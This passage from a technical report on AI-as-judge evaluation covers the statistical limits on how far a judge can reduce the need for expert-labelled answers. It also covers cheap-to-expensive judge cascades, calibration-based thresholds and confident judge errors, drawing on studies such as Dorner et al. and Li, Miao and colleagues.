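Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal occurs whenever the models are right on every yes/no question that the judge gets right. They also show that a judge that agrees with the known answers 90% of the time can overestimate or underestimate a model's pass rate by 10 points. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two models only if their true pass rates differ by more than 20 points, but the best models often differ by only a few.

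Having experts check a small random sample of answers removes this bias. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of all answers. On 200 randomly chosen ones, it accepts 162, but experts accept only 146. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample is 8 points too high, so the developer subtracts 8 points from its overall rate and gets 72%. An optimally weighted average of this figure and the experts' 73% is more precise than either alone.

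The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the known answers. If AI verdicts are free and unlimited, n known answers are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

known answers without a judge. The judge with rates of 95% and 60% has ρ² = 0.375 when it grades a model that is right 72.7% of the time, so 200 known answers would do the work of 320.

The main theorem of Dorner and colleagues limits this gain. If the judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at its task, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of known answers needed. The theorem assumes that verdicts and known answers are both simply right or wrong, that the cases with known answers are a random sample, and that the method is unbiased, meaning its estimates are correct on average. A slightly weaker limit holds when the judge gives a graded score.

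This is because a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least as many errors as there are wrong answers to find. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gets 90 of 100 verdicts right. In the most useful case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 errors are rejections of right answers. The 80 answers it accepts are then all right, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

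The variance of a single answer, a measure of how uncertain the developer is about it, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge. With the judge, it is zero for the answers the judge accepts and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for those it rejects, which averages 0.05. The developer needs 0.05/0.09, or 56%, as many known answers as before. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, this share falls towards 50%. The judge is less useful if its errors follow other patterns. If all 10 of its errors are wrong answers that it accepted, it has accepted everything and provides no information.

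The table shows how many known answers a developer would need to measure this model's 90% accuracy to within 3 points, with 95% confidence.

| Judge | Known answers needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 384 |
| Lenient judge of code comments (89% of verdicts right) | 357 |
| 90% right, errors split evenly between right and wrong answers | 308 |
| 90% right, all errors on right answers | 213 |
| 98% right, errors split evenly | 81 |

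The limit doesn't apply to the last judge, because that judge is more accurate than the model. A judge can be more accurate even if it couldn't do the model's task as well, for example because it has a reliable answer key. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that the judge will greatly reduce the number of known answers needed. If a judge is right 80% of the time on both right and wrong answers, and the model is right half the time, each known answer is only as useful as 1.56 known answers would be without the judge.

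Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on the open-ended requests of MT-Bench. Using a judge rarely cut the number of known answers needed by more than half, and did so only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. A developer testing a new model that may be better than any available judge can therefore expect to need at least half as many known answers as without a judge.

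### Keeping some verdicts and escalating the rest

In a *cascade*, a cheap first judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger, more expensive *fallback* judge. The developer sets the confidence threshold below which a case goes to the fallback.

Suppose the first judge keeps a share k of the cases, on which its accuracy is a₁, while the fallback's accuracy on those same cases would be a₂. On escalated cases, the cascade returns the fallback's own verdict, so it can't do better or worse there than the fallback alone. The whole difference comes from the kept cases:

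accuracy of cascade − accuracy of fallback = k(a₁ − a₂).

A cascade can be more accurate than its fallback judge alone only if the first judge is more accurate than the fallback on the cases it does not escalate. If the two judges are equally accurate on those cases, the cascade saves money without losing accuracy.

Two 2026 studies tested cascades that start with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra as the fallback, which costs 277 times as much per verdict as JEV. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict stood if its average confidence was high enough. Otherwise the pair went to the fallback, which didn't see JEV's verdict. The first two rows of the table use a confidence threshold of 0.9, which the researchers had fixed using 96 other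 pairs. The third row is a live test on two new sets of pairs, with a separate threshold for each.

| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cases escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270 pairs) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New pairs (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

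On RewardBench, JEV got 17 more of the roughly 1,000 kept pairs right than GPT-6 Astra would have. On JudgeBench, it got two fewer of the 95 kept pairs right.

The lead on RewardBench may come partly from mistakes in the test's labels. In a sample of 400 pairs, there were 29 on which exactly one of the two judges matched the label. The researchers had people examine those 29 without seeing the label or the verdicts. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 17, with JEV on 5 and with neither on 7. The cost savings don't depend on which judge was right, but the cascade may not be more accurate than GPT-6 Astra.

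The cascade worked well on JudgeBench because the fallback was much better than JEV. On the full set of 350 pairs, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong and misjudged only 9 of the 275 that JEV got right. Sending it every case would also have worked very well, but it would have been expensive.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the fallbacks were three cheaper AI judges that were often no more accurate than JEV. The study compared all the judges with human labels on nine sets of cases. The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets where most verdicts were ratings on a scale. The fallbacks gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases and repeated JEV's error in 242, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of JEV's, they would have repeated it about 50% of the time.

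Not all of the 84 confident errors are clearly wrong. Several people had rated the cases in six of the seven sets, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 errors from those sets. JEV and the other judges may often have given a defensible rating that differed from the average human rating. Still, sending these cases to another AI judge would almost never have produced the human label.

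These cascades improved accuracy very little. With a threshold chosen on half the cases and tested on the other half, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points, and on six of the nine sets the cascades did worse. On seven of the nine sets, they still matched the best of the three other judges at less than half its cost.

Both studies therefore support using cascades to save money. They differ on accuracy mainly because Li, Miao and colleagues used a much stronger fallback and tried only to preserve its accuracy.

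A cascade between two equally accurate judges can still improve accuracy if they find different cases difficult. In the earlier example, two judges with 80% accuracy reached 87.5% together for this reason. If both had found the same cases hard, the fallback would have done no better than the first judge on the escalated cases, and accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

### Choosing a threshold with known answers

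The right threshold for escalation depends on the task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, JEV could keep every verdict on RewardBench but had to escalate 90% of cases on JudgeBench. A developer therefore needs cases with known answers from their own task to set the threshold.

Li, Miao and colleagues simulated the cascade on labelled cases and looked for the cheapest threshold that would lose at most two points compared with the fallback. When they used only the measured loss, the chosen threshold lost more than two points on other cases in 40–50% of simulations, however many labels they used. When they required even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points, the threshold exceeded that limit in about 5% of simulations with roughly 100 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced that rate to 0.6%.

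The pessimistic estimate allows for the possibility that a sample gave good results by luck. Separate thresholds keep easy cases from hiding losses on hard ones. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the fixed thresholds came from JudgeBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, those 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) go further and guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, their method uses a calibration set (a sample of cases with human labels) to set the confidence threshold.

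A calibration set can support such a guarantee through a simple test. Suppose a developer wants kept verdicts to agree with people at least 90% of the time, and a threshold keeps 100 labelled cases. If the true agreement rate were only 90%, the judge would disagree with people on four or fewer of the 100 in about 2% of samples, and on five or fewer in about 6%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure can therefore accept the threshold with four disagreements but not with five. Trying many thresholds until one passes would make a lucky result more likely, so the developer has to allow for the number of attempts.

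A guarantee of this kind holds only if future cases resemble the calibration cases. It covers the average over all kept verdicts, so a particular type of case can still have a much higher error rate. It also doesn't determine how many cases the judge will keep, so a strict requirement may mean escalating nearly all of them. If the people who labelled the calibration cases share a misconception, the judge can meet the guarantee by repeating it.

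### Confident verdicts that need another look

A confidence threshold misses errors that the first judge makes confidently. In Li, Miao and colleagues' experiments, a misleading style made these errors more likely. Among the verdicts JEV gave with at least 0.9 confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was written more elaborately, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was. When JEV judged whether general prose contained false statements, with no source to check it against, it was right in 53.5% of cases but had an average confidence of 0.91. No threshold would have helped on this task, because JEV's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

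Sometimes the right verdict is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges factual claims with evidence for and against them. The judges could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". The instructions described "conflicting" in detail, included three examples of it and told judges not to pick a side in such cases. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, a panel of three judges still picked a side 28 times (18.7%). Four newer judges, tested individually, did so on 21.3–48.0% of the claims.

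One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, or a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have kept the verdict.

Xu asked the judges in a separate conversation whether the evidence on each claim was seriously divided. Two of the judges answered yes for about two-thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, but for fewer than 12% of the claims on which picking a side was correct. A developer could use this question to decide what to escalate, even when the judge is confident in its verdict.

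Xu also had the judges break the task into parts. This reduced the problem, but partly because it made them label one-sided evidence as conflicting. All of these rates depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has independently checked how reliable its "conflicting" label is.

No escalation rule based on the judge's own answers will catch every confident error. A developer can estimate how common these errors are by having experts check a random sample of the verdicts that were not escalated. Experts who check only escalated cases will never see these errors. If 3% of the verdicts that were not escalated are wrong, there is about a 5% chance that a random sample of 100 contains no errors, so a clean sample of that size rules out only error rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take a clean sample of about 300.
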